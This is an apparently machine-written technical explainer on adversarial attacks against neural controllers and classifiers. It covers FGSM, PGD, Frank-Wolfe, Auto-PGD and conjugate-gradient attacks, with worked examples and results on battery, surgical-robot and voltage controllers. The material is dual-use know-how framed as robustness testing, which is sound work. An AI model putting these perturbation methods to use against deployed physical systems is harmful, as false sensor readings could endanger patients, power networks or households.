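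Most attack software has no grouped loss, so Broda-Milian and colleagues add a final layer to the copy of the network used for the attack. This "bifurcation layer" outputs only the highest charge score and the highest discharge score. An ordinary untargeted attack on these two outputs is then used to try to switch the battery from charging to discharging, or vice versa.

They treat the layer as equivalent to the grouped loss, but the two can differ once the scores change. Suppose an attack lowers "charge 10%" to 1.0 while "charge 25%" is at 1.5 and "discharge 10%" is at 1.2. The grouped loss is now 0.2, which looks like success, yet the controller still charges. The layer compares 1.5 with 1.2 and correctly counts this as a failure, so it is the safer choice.

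### Continuous actions need a threshold

Because a continuous controller has no boundary between one action and the next, Broda-Milian and colleagues consider minimum-norm attacks unsuitable for it. The attack can still run if it has to change the action by at least a threshold τ:

minimise ‖δ‖ over δ, subject to ‖π(x + δ) − π(x)‖ ≥ τ and 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1,

where π(x) is the action that the controller takes on observation x.

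The result depends heavily on τ. If the action rises linearly by 1 per unit of one reading and by 0.5 per unit of another, the smallest l∞ perturbation is τ/1.5, which is 0.033 for τ = 0.05 and 0.2 for τ = 0.3. A reported distance therefore can't be interpreted without its threshold. It is best to choose τ by its physical effect. On a 10 kWh battery, for example, τ = 0.25 means that 2.5 kWh is misdirected in an hour.

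For a battery, zero is also a natural boundary, since it separates charging from discharging. Broda-Milian and colleagues use this in their continuous version of the bifurcation layer, which turns the single output u into the pair (u, −u), so that the larger of the two switches when u changes sign. A minimum-norm attack on this pair would have a boundary to cross, but it would stop with the battery almost idle, so a tester interested in substantial discharge should set the threshold some way past zero.

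Maximum-confidence attacks need no threshold, since they can maximise the squared or absolute difference between the original and the attacked action. However, the squared difference is at its minimum when the perturbation is zero, so its gradient there is zero and an attack that starts at the true observation never moves. A small random starting perturbation solves this, as does a directional loss, such as −u when the controller is charging.

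Broda-Milian and colleagues measure an attack's effect by the mean absolute difference between the original and attacked actions and by the share of time steps at which the attack reverses charging and discharging, rather than by a success rate.

### The largest change of action may not be the most harmful

When a battery is 95% full, an attack that changes "charge 5%" to "charge 100%" greatly changes the action but not the result, because the battery can only accept another 5%. Changing "charge 5%" to "discharge 30%" is a much smaller deviation, but it could leave the house short of stored energy for the evening peak.

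Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, studied this problem in what they call a state-adversarial Markov decision process, which models an observation attack at every time step. They proved that the loss of total reward is at most

α × D,

where D is the largest change in the controller's action probabilities that any permitted perturbation can cause (measured by total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1). If the probabilities hardly change, the harm must be limited. The theorem does not say that a large change causes great harm.

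The guarantee is also very loose. The constant α is 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] times the largest reward per step, where γ is the discount factor, the weight given to each later step relative to the one before. At γ = 0.99, α is 19,802 times the largest reward per step. Total reward can never fall by more than 200 times the largest reward per step, so the theorem only adds information when D is below about 0.01.

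The paper uses two kinds of loss. The maximal action difference (MAD) attack maximises the divergence between the action distributions before and after the perturbation. For a controller that draws its action from a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and fixed covariance Σ, this comes down to maximising

(μ(x) − μ(x + δ))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(x) − μ(x + δ)),

a squared change in the mean action that gives more weight to the components with less random variation.

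The alternative relies on an estimate of long-run reward. A critic Q(x, a) is a network that estimates the total future reward from taking action a in state x, and the attack looks for the perturbation that minimises

Q(x, π(x + δ)).

The true state x appears in the first position because the battery is in that state, and only the action comes from the false reading. An earlier version of this attack put the false observation in both positions, and Zhang and colleagues found that the corrected form worked better. Minimising the estimated value of the false observation is a mistake for the same reason, because this favours readings that describe a bad situation, which need not lead to a bad action.

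A critic left over from training may be inaccurate, or not smooth enough to give useful gradients. For their Robust Sarsa attack, Zhang and colleagues trained a new critic on recordings of the finished controller, with a penalty for sharp changes in value between similar actions. On Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, the controller's reward was 4,620 without attack. MAD reduced it to 4,469, only slightly lower than random noise did (4,480). Robust Sarsa reduced it to 914 with the same l∞ budget of 0.05.

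An attack can aim to cause harm other than lost reward. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* describes an attack guided by a model of the safety constraints. The attacker learns this model and a stand-in for the controller from recordings of safe behaviour.

### Adversaries that plan ahead

Even a perfect critic of the undisturbed controller would miss some of the possible harm, because its estimates assume that the attack ends after the current step. A persistent attacker might accept a harmless action now to reach a state where the next false reading does more damage. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) describes attacks that ignore these later effects as "myopic" and proves that the common step-by-step losses can miss the strongest attack.

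The direct solution is to train the attacker by reinforcement learning as well. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses a second network as the adversary. This network reads the true state and outputs a perturbation, which the method then clips to the budget. The adversary's reward is the negative of the controller's. The controller is part of the adversary's environment, so the method doesn't need the controller's weights or gradients.

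The same paper gives a small example without a neural network. A controller must cross a grid to a target while avoiding traps, and the adversary can misreport the controller's position by one cell. The controller's policy is optimal when the readings are true, but the trained adversary can make the controller hit a trap repeatedly. Better network training would not remove this weakness, because the policy itself relies on accurate positions.

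However, the adversary has to learn a perturbation for every reading, which is difficult when the observation is an image. Sun and colleagues split the task in two. A "director", trained by reinforcement learning, chooses the direction in which to push the controller's action, and a gradient attack then finds the perturbation. For a discrete controller, the director chooses a target action.

Broda-Milian and colleagues also trained a policy to choose harmful targets, but theirs learned by operating the battery directly. Sun and colleagues' director trains with the gradient attack, so it can learn which targets the attack can reach within its budget.

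Sun and colleagues compared the methods on four simulated walking robots with continuous actions. The table gives the average reward per run, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack:

| Robot (l∞ budget) | No attack | Random noise | MAD | Robust Sarsa | Learned adversary | Director and gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (0.075) | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker (0.05) | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
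| HalfCheetah (0.15) | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant (0.15) | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

The order is almost the same on every robot. Attacks that account for reward beat MAD, and attacks that plan ahead beat the rest. In the 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues observed the behavior behind the negative numbers. Robust Sarsa made the robot stop, while the learned adversary made it move backwards.

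The gaps between attacks also matter for controllers trained to be robust. One such controller for the Ant robot earned a reward of 2,511 against the learned adversary but −1,296 against Sun and colleagues' attack at the same budget. Both attacks are optimal in theory, but only if training finds the best adversary, and it clearly had not done so for the learned adversary.

The results on Atari games are less consistent. On Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, lowering the probability of the preferred action cut one controller's score from 21 to −10, while pushing the controller towards the action with the lowest estimated value cut it only to 14. On RoadRunner, the value-based loss lowered the score far more. The learned adversary barely affected scores on either game because it failed to learn a good attack on images in the training time allowed. The director and gradient attack reduced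 both controllers to the lowest possible score. A tester limited to step-by-step attacks should therefore try more than one loss.

### Disrupting and steering a surgical robot

Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies*, used these losses to attack controllers for a physical da Vinci surgical robot in 620 trials on artificial tissue. The robot had to either remove a fragment of foam from a wound or push a needle through a raised wound. The attacks changed the camera image but not the robot's joint readings.

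The study used two losses. If a is the original action and a′ is the action under attack, a disruptive attack maximises ‖a′ − a‖². A steering attack minimises ‖a′ − (a + b)‖², where b is the movement the attacker wants to add at each joint. One of the methods, PGD, computed a new perturbation for every camera image.

Without an attack, the three controllers succeeded in 70–90% of the foam trials and 50–70% of the needle trials. Random noise made little difference. Under disruptive PGD, every controller failed every trial on both tasks. Each combination had only ten trials, so the true success rates could be somewhat above zero.

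PGD with the steering loss also made nearly all the trials fail, but it hardly moved the targeted joint in the intended direction. The average shift was between −1.1% and 0.8% of the original movement, and in four of the six combinations it was negative, so the joint moved slightly the wrong way. A tester who counted failed tasks would have missed this and called the attack a success.

Jin and colleagues steered the controller more with a trained generator, which disguises the perturbation as a change in lighting, than with PGD. The generator shifted the joint by 1.9–4.6% per step in the foam task and 0.2–0.7% in the needle task, where the tissue resists the movement. These shifts can add up over a run. The generator has no fixed norm budget, so part of its advantage comes from being allowed to make larger changes to the image.

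## One gradient step or many: FGSM and PGD

An attack can raise its loss in one gradient step or many. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes one gradient and then moves every reading by the full budget. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and computes a new gradient before each one.

### The best single step

FGSM treats the loss near the observation as a straight-line function of the perturbation:

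L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g · δ.

Here g is the gradient of the loss at x. As with the linear margin, each reading can move independently under an l∞ budget, so the best perturbation moves every reading by ε in the direction of its own gradient entry:

δ = ε sign(g).

This is the exact solution of the linearised problem. Other norms have their own exact solutions. On the two-reading controller with the negative margin as the loss, g is (1, 0.5) at the starting point, and a budget of 0.2 gives:

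| Norm | Best perturbation for the linearised loss | On the example | Predicted margin | Actual margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l∞ | ε sign(g) | (0.2, 0.2) | 0 | 0.32 |
| l2 | ε g / ‖g‖₂ | (0.18, 0.09) | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| l1 | the whole budget on the reading with the largest absolute entry in g | (0.2, 0) | 0.10 | 0.10 |

FGSM is the single step that failed on this controller earlier. The l1 perturbation, (0.2, 0), also satisfies the l∞ budget and works much better than FGSM. When a reading reaches the end of its range, Huang and colleagues' l1 version of FGSM applies the rest of the budget to the reading with the next-largest gradient entry.

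Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced FGSM in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* to support an argument about why adversarial examples exist. In a linear model, small changes to many inputs add up. If the gradient entries have an average size of 0.2, an l∞ budget of 0.02 can change the output by 0.12 with 31 inputs and by 12 with the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image. They proposed that neural networks are linear enough to have the same weakness.

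Logistic regression has a linear margin, so FGSM finds the worst perturbation exactly. On a logistic regression model that tells handwritten 3s from 7s, FGSM raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. At the same ε, it made a nonlinear network misclassify 89.4% of handwritten digits, which the FGSM paper took as evidence for the linear explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the straight-line assumption directly and found that networks are less linear along the FGSM direction than along random ones, so FGSM's success doesn't show that the assumption holds.

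Some accounts leave out the sign function. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), for example, prints the perturbation as ε times the gradient. In that formula ε does not cap the size of the perturbation, which also depends on the size of the gradient. Under the margin loss, multiplying a controller's scores by ten would make the perturbation ten times larger.

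### The 2017 attacks on game-playing controllers

Huang and colleagues used FGSM to attack controllers for four Atari games: Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They trained the controllers with three reinforcement learning algorithms. Deep Q-networks (DQN) estimate the future reward from each action, while A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic) and TRPO (trust region policy optimization) learn a probability for each action. Each observation contained the last four screens, each reduced to 84 × 84 brightness values, for a total of 28,224 numbers between 0 and 1. They trained five controllers for each game and algorithm, tested up to three of the best, and averaged each score over ten runs.

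An l∞ budget of 0.001 cut the score by half or more in many cases. A change this small is lost when the image is converted to an ordinary 8-bit format, where brightness levels are about 0.004 apart. An attacker would therefore have to alter the numbers inside the system rather than the picture on the screen.

At the same ε, the l1 attack lowered scores the most. At ε = 0.001, its total budget of ε times 28,224 is enough to turn 28 values from black to white. In one Pong example, the perturbation added a fake ball below the real one, and the controller missed the real ball. DQN controllers were generally the most vulnerable, especially to l∞ attacks. Perturbations computed on a separately trained controller also lowered scores, but less than those computed on the target.

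These experiments showed that small perturbations could disrupt a trained policy. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) describes the attacks that followed, from perturbing a limited number of time steps to training an adversary by reinforcement learning.

Researchers still use FGSM for training and for tests that need little compute. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adapts it to continuous actions in two ways. One version pushes the controller towards a random target near its original action. The other lowers a critic's estimate of the action's value.

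*Gimitest* (2026), a tool for testing policies, also describes Huang and colleagues' assumption that the controller's preferred action is correct. When that action is wrong, pushing the controller away from it can improve the result. Mohan and colleagues saw this with a poorly trained controller for LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing. Over budgets from 0 to 0.05, the controller's average return was 1.28 times its undisturbed level under FGSM and 1.43 times under PGD.

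### Projected gradient descent, step by step

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD the standard iterative attack. Under an l∞ budget it works as follows:

1. Start with δ at zero or at a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at x + δ.
3. Add a fixed step size α to each reading whose gradient entry is positive, and subtract α from each reading whose entry is negative.
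4. Project the result back into the permitted region. Any entry of δ above ε becomes ε, any entry below −ε becomes −ε, and any reading outside its range moves to the nearest end of the range.
5. Repeat from stage 2 for a set number of steps, and keep the perturbation with the highest loss.
6. If there is budget for restarts, run the whole search again from other random points and keep the best result.

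Leaving aside the limits on the readings, each update is

δₖ₊₁ = clip(δₖ + α sign(∇L(x + δₖ)), −ε, ε).

The l∞ version of PGD uses the sign of the gradient, which descriptions of PGD as "following the gradient" often omit. Mądry and colleagues chose the sign because it makes the step size easier to set. Every reading with a nonzero gradient entry moves by α before projection, whether its entry is 0.001 or 1,000. The l2 version moves a distance α along the gradient and shortens δ if it becomes longer than ε.

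The projection must be centered on the true observation. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) gives a formula that projects around the current perturbed point instead, and an attack that implements it literally could drift beyond the budget.

Carlini and colleagues note that the Basic Iterative Method (iterated FGSM) is nearly identical to PGD without the random start. Running both attacks adds little to a test.

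With a budget of 0.2 and a step size of 0.1, PGD finds the failure that FGSM missed on the two-reading controller:

| Step | Gradient before the step | New perturbation | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | – | (0, 0) | 0.30 |
| 1 | (1, 0.5) | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.23 |
| 2 | (0.2, −0.3) | (0.2, 0) | 0.10 |
| 3 | (1, −1.1) | (0.2, −0.1) | −0.01 |
| 4 | (1.8, −1.1) | (0.2, −0.2) | −0.12 |

After the first step, the second gradient entry changes sign, so PGD starts to lower the second reading. Step 3 would move the first reading to 0.3, but the projection returns it to 0.2. The last row shows the lowest margin possible within the budget, and further steps do not change the perturbation.

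### What the extra steps find

One step is often enough to make an undefended network fail. FGSM at ε = 0.3 reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' ordinary digit classifier from 99.2% to 6.4%. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) recorded 20-step PGD runs on small clothing-image classifiers. The undefended network misclassified most images at the first update after a random start.

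The difference between FGSM and PGD appears mainly on networks trained to resist attack. On one such CIFAR-10 classifier, Mądry and colleagues measured 87.3% accuracy without attack, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. Testing with FGSM alone would therefore overestimate the network's accuracy under attack by more than ten percentage points.

Durgule's results suggest why the quality of a single step varies so much. He measured the cosine similarity between the gradients before and after a step (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular). Early in the attack, it averaged 0.76 on a network trained against a budget of 0.1, but only 0.20 on one trained against 0.2. In the two-reading example it is 0.12 after the first step of 0.1, so the starting gradient is a poor guide to the rest of the search.

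For controllers, a more thorough search does not always cause a larger loss of reward. Chung and Zhang (2026), in *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, compared the attacks on a controller that manages batteries and other equipment on a simulated power network. Both attacks altered only the voltage readings, at an l∞ budget of 0.1, and pushed the controller towards the action with the lowest estimated value. The table covers 50 simulated days:

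| Measure | No attack | FGSM | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward per day | −7.11 | −23.34 | −19.96 |
| Average fall in estimated action value | – | 0.93 | 1.88 |
| Voltage violations | 650 | 3,000 | 5,437 |
| Readings moved by the full budget | – | 92.1% | 43.9% |

PGD lowered the estimated value twice as much as FGSM did and caused far more voltage violations, but FGSM lowered the reward more. The reward also includes power losses and the cost of operating equipment, so the attack that causes the most violations may not produce the lowest reward. Based on these results, a tester concerned with unsafe voltages would choose PGD.

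Mohan and colleagues also found mixed results. On LunarLander, again averaged over budgets from 0 to 0.05, a continuous controller kept 97% of its undisturbed return under FGSM but only 59% under PGD. FGSM was the stronger attack on a DQN controller, which kept 79% under FGSM and 85% under PGD. Carlini and colleagues warn that when an iterative attack does worse than a single step, something may be wrong with the iterative attack. Here, PGD may have increased the loss more than FGSM without reducing the return more, as happened for Chung and Zhang, but the step size may also have weakened PGD.

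The evidence is enough to rule out FGSM as the only test of a controller. Carlini and colleagues say that FGSM's inventors proposed it to demonstrate the linearity of networks, not as a strong attack, and advise against using it alone. Mądry and colleagues point to a paper that tested only with FGSM and reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. When ε is above 0.5, an attacker can turn every image the same uniform grey, so the true accuracy could not have been that high.

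FGSM can be especially misleading as a test of networks trained on one-step attacks. In "catastrophic overfitting", described by You and Lee, such a network keeps resisting one-step attacks but loses its resistance to PGD. Chung and Zhang saw a milder form of this. Their FGSM-trained controller had no voltage violations under FGSM but 257 under PGD, while their PGD-trained controller had none under either attack.

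### Step sizes and restarts

Mohan and colleagues use ten steps of ε/10 by default, so the perturbation to a reading can reach ε only if every step moves it in the same direction. On the two-reading controller with ε = 0.2, each step is 0.02. PGD raises the second reading for four steps, then lowers it for the remaining six, and ends at a perturbation of (0.20, −0.04) with a margin of 0.056. The attack fails, although three more steps would have changed the action.

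Other common settings let PGD reverse direction. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) uses T steps of 2.5ε/T, which total 2.5ε, enough to cross the whole permitted interval from −ε to ε. Chung and Zhang's 20 steps of 0.0125 follow the same ratio, and Durgule uses 20 steps of ε/4. With ten steps on the two-reading controller, the 2.5ε/T rule gives a step size of 0.05, and PGD changes the action at the sixth step.

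Chiang, Geiping and colleagues (2019) found in *WITCHcraft* that iterative attacks without restarts are highly sensitive to the step size. Their version of PGD, which draws the step size at random, outperformed ordinary PGD on CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits with no extra computation.

PGD's result also depends on where it starts. If it starts at (−0.1, 0.15) on the two-reading controller with a step size of 0.1, it moves to (−0.2, 0.2), where the margin is 0.08. Any small permitted move from that corner raises the margin, so it stays there and misses the change of action at (0.2, −0.2). PGD would have found this failure if it had started at the true observation, so a random start is not always better. Carlini and colleagues report that using at least ten random starting points works well.

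Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images to test how much restarts could strengthen the attack. The runs ended at widely separated perturbations, but the final losses for each image were very similar. They therefore conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD.

PGD runs that reach similar losses can still produce different decisions when an image is close to the decision boundary. On a digit classifier trained to resist attack, 40 steps of PGD left 93.2% accuracy with one start and 90.4% with 20. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports a larger effect from restarts on a CIFAR-10 classifier. Increasing the number of steps to 100 without restarts lowered accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%, while 100 steps with 1,000 restarts lowered it to 52.9%. The 52.9% figure was measured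 on a subset of 1,000 images, so its standard error is about 1.6 percentage points.

### When PGD walks in circles

PGD can fail to find an adversarial perturbation if its step size is too large. With a step size of 0.4 on the two-reading controller, the first step goes to (0.4, 0.4), which the projection reduces to (0.2, 0.2). Both gradient entries are negative there, so the next step goes to (−0.2, −0.2), where the margin is 0.92. Both entries are positive at this point, so PGD returns to (0.2, 0.2) and alternates between the two points forever.

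*Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) uses such cycles to save computation. With a fixed step size and no randomness or momentum, the next perturbation depends only on the current one, so if PGD returns to an earlier perturbation, it must repeat the same sequence. The method stores a hash (a short numerical fingerprint) of each perturbation and stops when a hash recurs. On the two-reading controller with a step size of 0.4, it would stop after three steps, even if the limit were 1,000.

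They tested the method on 12 image classifiers trained to resist attack, with a step size of ε/4 and a limit of 1,000 steps per image. PGD gave the same accuracy with and without the early stop, but the number of steps fell considerably on most of the classifiers:

| Image collection | Reduction in steps for each classifier |
|---|---|
| ImageNet | 42%, 90%, 91%, 91%, 92% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46%, 95%, 96% |
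| CIFAR-100 | 2%, 2%, 96%, 96% |

(CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 labels.)

Some of the saving comes from stopping as soon as the label changes. Successful attacks took a median of two or three steps, but according to the paper, three popular attack libraries run to the step limit even after the attack succeeds. For a controller, stopping at the first changed action is fine for measuring the success rate but not the lowest margin, because PGD could have continued to lower the margin.

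Once a run enters a cycle, continuing it will find nothing new, but a run from another start still might. On the two-reading controller with the step size of 0.4, a random start has about a 28% chance of leading to (0.2, −0.2), so ten independent starts have about a 96% chance of finding the failure. Doldo and colleagues also tried restarting after each cycle, but this lowered measured accuracy on their classifiers by at most 0.34 percentage points.

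They then compared fixed-step PGD with Auto-PGD, which Croce and Hein had designed partly to avoid the weaknesses of a fixed step. Both attacks had up to 500 steps per image, which Auto-PGD divided among five starts. PGD without restarts was stronger on five of the seven CIFAR classifiers, and Auto-PGD was stronger on the other two.

On three of the seven, the results differed by at most 1.3 percentage points. On the other four, PGD was ahead by 7 to 11 points, a surprisingly large gap for two attacks that follow the same kind of gradient. Doldo and colleagues ran Auto-PGD only with cross-entropy in this comparison, although they say that using the difference-of-logits ratio instead changed little in their trials. The results support using fixed-step PGD as a low-compute first attack, but they don't show that it is generally stronger.

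### Frank-Wolfe attacks, which need no projection

A Frank-Wolfe attack stays within the budget without projecting. At each step it finds the perturbation v that would be best if the loss were linear, which under l∞ is the FGSM answer ε sign(g). It then moves part of the way there:

δₖ₊₁ = (1 − γₖ)δₖ + γₖv.

The new point is a weighted average of two permitted perturbations, so it is also permitted. A standard choice of weight is γₖ = 2/(k + 2), starting at k = 0, which makes the first step identical to FGSM and gives each later step less weight. On the two-reading controller with ε = 0.2, the attack goes to (0.2, 0.2), back to (−0.07, −0.07) and then to (0.07, 0.07). From there it moves towards (0.2, −0.2), and the action changes at the eighth step. PGD needed only three steps with a step size of 0.1, but with a step size of 0.4 it gets stuck moving back and forth. Frank-Wolfe avoids this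 because its steps shrink.

Projection is trivial under l∞ and l2. Under l1 it requires a more complicated procedure, whereas the Frank-Wolfe target simply puts the whole budget on the reading with the largest gradient entry. Korotkova and Katrutsa (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe Methods for Constructing White-Box Adversarial Attacks*, compared the two approaches under l1. On a CIFAR-10 classifier with 94.37% accuracy, ten steps at a budget of 64/255 gave:

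| Attack | Accuracy | Values changed per image | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 94.19% | 2,957 | 1.305 s |
| Frank-Wolfe | 92.08% | 2.8 | 0.013 s |

Neither attack was very effective, because this budget allows a total change of only 0.25 across 3,072 values. PGD spread that change over nearly the whole image, while Frank-Wolfe concentrated it where the gradient was largest. Variants with momentum or other refinements did no better than the basic method.

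The hundredfold difference in speed probably has little to do with projection. FGSM was run under l∞, so it needed no l1 projection, but its single gradient still took 0.154 seconds, compared with 0.001 seconds for one Frank-Wolfe step. On a larger network, ten steps took similar times, 4.0 seconds with PGD and 4.8 with Frank-Wolfe.

The experiments did not include controllers. Still, Frank-Wolfe tends to change only a few values, so it could help a tester check whether one or two false sensor readings are enough to change an action.

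## Automatic step sizes and conjugate gradients: Auto-PGD and ACG

On the two-reading controller, fixed-step PGD ran out of steps with a step size of 0.02 and alternated between two corners with a step size of 0.4. Auto-PGD removes the need to guess a step size by starting with very large steps and shortening them when progress slows. *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (Yamamura, Sato and colleagues, 2022) introduced Auto Conjugate Gradient (ACG), which keeps this step-size rule but changes the direction of each step.

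### How Auto-PGD sets its step

Croce and Hein noticed that the loss in a PGD run levels off after a few steps unless the step size is extremely small, and that such small steps don't give better results. The number of steps is therefore a poor measure of an attack's strength. They also objected that PGD never checks whether it is making progress.

Under an l∞ budget, each step of Auto-PGD has two parts:

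z = P(δₖ + η sign(gₖ))

δₖ₊₁ = P(δₖ + 0.75(z − δₖ) + 0.25(δₖ − δₖ₋₁))

Here gₖ is the gradient of the loss at the current perturbation δₖ, η is the step size, and P is the projection back into the permitted region. The point z is where an ordinary PGD step would end. Auto-PGD moves three quarters of the way to z and adds a quarter of its previous movement. This added term is called momentum. The first step has no previous movement, so it is an ordinary PGD step.

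The step size starts at 2ε, the full width of the interval from −ε to ε. A step that large moves every reading with a nonzero gradient entry to one end of its interval, wherever the reading started.

Auto-PGD reviews the step size at checkpoints. The first comes after 22% of the steps, and each later interval is 3 percentage points shorter than the one before it, down to a minimum of 6. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each one, the attack halves the step size if either of these is true:

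- The loss rose in fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint.
- The attack kept the same step size at the last checkpoint and has not improved on its best loss since.

The stall test in the second bullet catches some cycles that pass the 75% test. For example, if the loss repeatedly rises for three steps and then drops back to where it began, it rises on 75% of steps with no net increase.

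After halving the step size, Auto-PGD continues from the best perturbation it has found. It explores the whole permitted region with large steps early on, then refines the best result with smaller ones. If the attack halves the step size at all eight checkpoints, it finishes with steps of ε/128.

The tester has to choose the number of steps in advance, because the checkpoints are set at fractions of that number. A 1,000-step run stopped after 100 steps differs from a 100-step run because it wouldn't reach its first checkpoint until step 220 and would still be taking steps of 2ε.

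### How much the automatic step helps

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD (three step sizes, with and without momentum) on 43 classifiers trained to resist l∞ attacks. The table shows how often Auto-PGD beat all six, and the classifiers' average accuracy under each attack. The PGD column gives results for PGD with momentum and a step size of ε/4, the version that most often did best.

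| Loss | Auto-PGD beat all six | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 32 of 43 | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Margin loss | 37 of 43 | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| Difference-of-logits ratio | 35 of 43 | 50.47% | 48.53% |

The automatic step improved on a good fixed step by one or two percentage points. Auto-PGD did worse mostly on classifiers whose defences distort the gradient, where a fixed step of 2ε worked best.

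Doldo and colleagues' fixed-step PGD beat Auto-PGD on five of seven classifiers. They called Croce and Hein's original comparison not completely fair because it gave PGD five runs of 100 steps, with no early restart when a run began to cycle. The objection is reasonable, but early restarts made little difference in Doldo and colleagues' own tests.

Doldo and colleagues' large gaps in favour of PGD look doubtful for another reason. Their Auto-PGD left 69.35% accuracy on one CIFAR-10 classifier, while Yamamura and colleagues' Auto-PGD left 60.65% on the same classifier, both from five starts. The losses were different (cross-entropy and the difference-of-logits ratio), but Doldo and colleagues say the choice of loss hardly changed their results. They used the Auto-PGD code from AutoAttack, so the cause of the discrepancy isn't clear.

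In a larger comparison, *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) found almost no difference between Auto-PGD and ACG when both ran for 100 steps on 29 classifiers. With cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD was ahead on 26 classifiers, tied on two and behind on one, and the results never differed by more than 0.41 percentage points.

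Their own attack, the Probability Margin Attack (PMA), uses a fixed step-size schedule instead of monitoring progress. The step size falls smoothly from 2ε to nearly zero over the first 25 steps, then jumps back to 2ε and falls again over the other 75. PMA left accuracy 0.4 to 0.8 points lower than Auto-PGD on all 29 classifiers, even when Auto-PGD used the same probability-based loss. Part of this gain may come from PMA's first 25 steps, which use only one half of that loss. Still, a fixed schedule is evidently another good way to shorten the steps.

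Auto-PGD is still the usual reference. Liu and colleagues wrote in 2026 that major advances in gradient attacks had been hard to achieve since Auto-PGD was published. Two of the four attacks in AutoAttack are versions of Auto-PGD, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes AutoAttack's popularity partly to its fixed settings.

A standard attack can still miss failures. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) tested a CIFAR-10 classifier with random internal states. Its accuracy was 76.6% under the version of AutoAttack meant for randomised networks, but only 70.6% under perturbations they computed with PGD on a different network.

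### Conjugate gradients on a stretched bowl

Yamamura and colleagues started from a known weakness of following the gradient. It works badly on functions that are badly scaled, meaning that they curve much more sharply in one direction than in another. A simple example is

f(u, v) = ½(u² + 100v²),

whose minimum is at (0, 0). From the point (100, 1), the minimum lies almost straight along the u axis. But the gradient there is (100, 100), so steepest descent sets off diagonally. Going as far as is useful in that direction leads to (98.02, −0.98), on the other side of the valley and hardly any closer to the minimum. The next step crosses back. Each step lowers f by only 4%, and after 100 steps f is still at 1.8% of its starting value.

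The conjugate gradient method, which Magnus Hestenes and Eduard Stiefel published in 1952 for solving linear equations, corrects the direction using the previous one. At (98.02, −0.98), the gradient is (98.02, −98.02). The method takes the downhill direction and adds a multiple β of the old direction, (−100, −100). The Hestenes–Stiefel formula gives β = 0.961, so the new direction is

(−98.02, 98.02) + 0.961 × (−100, −100) = (−194.1, 1.94).

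This points exactly at the minimum, and the method arrives on its second step.

Two directions s and t are conjugate if sᵀAt = 0, where A is the matrix of second derivatives (here, 1 and 100 on the diagonal). Moving along t then leaves the slope along s unchanged. After minimising along s, the method can therefore minimise along t without undoing the first minimisation, whereas steepest descent undoes earlier progress as it zigzags across the valley. On a strictly convex quadratic function of n variables, the method reaches the minimum in at most n steps if each step goes exactly to the lowest point along its direction.

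### The ACG attack, line by line

ACG applies this idea to raising the attack's loss, so the signs are the reverse of those in minimisation. It works as follows:

1. Start at the centre of the permitted region, with η = 2ε. The first direction s₀ is the gradient g₀.
2. Move to δₖ₊₁ = P(δₖ + η sign(sₖ)).
3. If the loss is the highest so far, save the new perturbation, along with the previous perturbation and the direction that led from one to the other.
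4. At Auto-PGD's checkpoints, apply its two tests. If either calls for a smaller step, halve η and return to the saved perturbation, restoring the previous perturbation and direction as well.
5. Compute the gradient at the current perturbation and its change since the previous one, yₖ₋₁ = gₖ₋₁ − gₖ.
6. Compute the Hestenes–Stiefel coefficient, βₖ = ⟨−gₖ, yₖ₋₁⟩ / ⟨sₖ₋₁, yₖ₋₁⟩. The angle brackets mean the sum of the products of matching entries. If the denominator is zero, set βₖ to 0.
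7. Set the new direction to sₖ = gₖ + βₖsₖ₋₁, and repeat from stage 2 until the steps run out.

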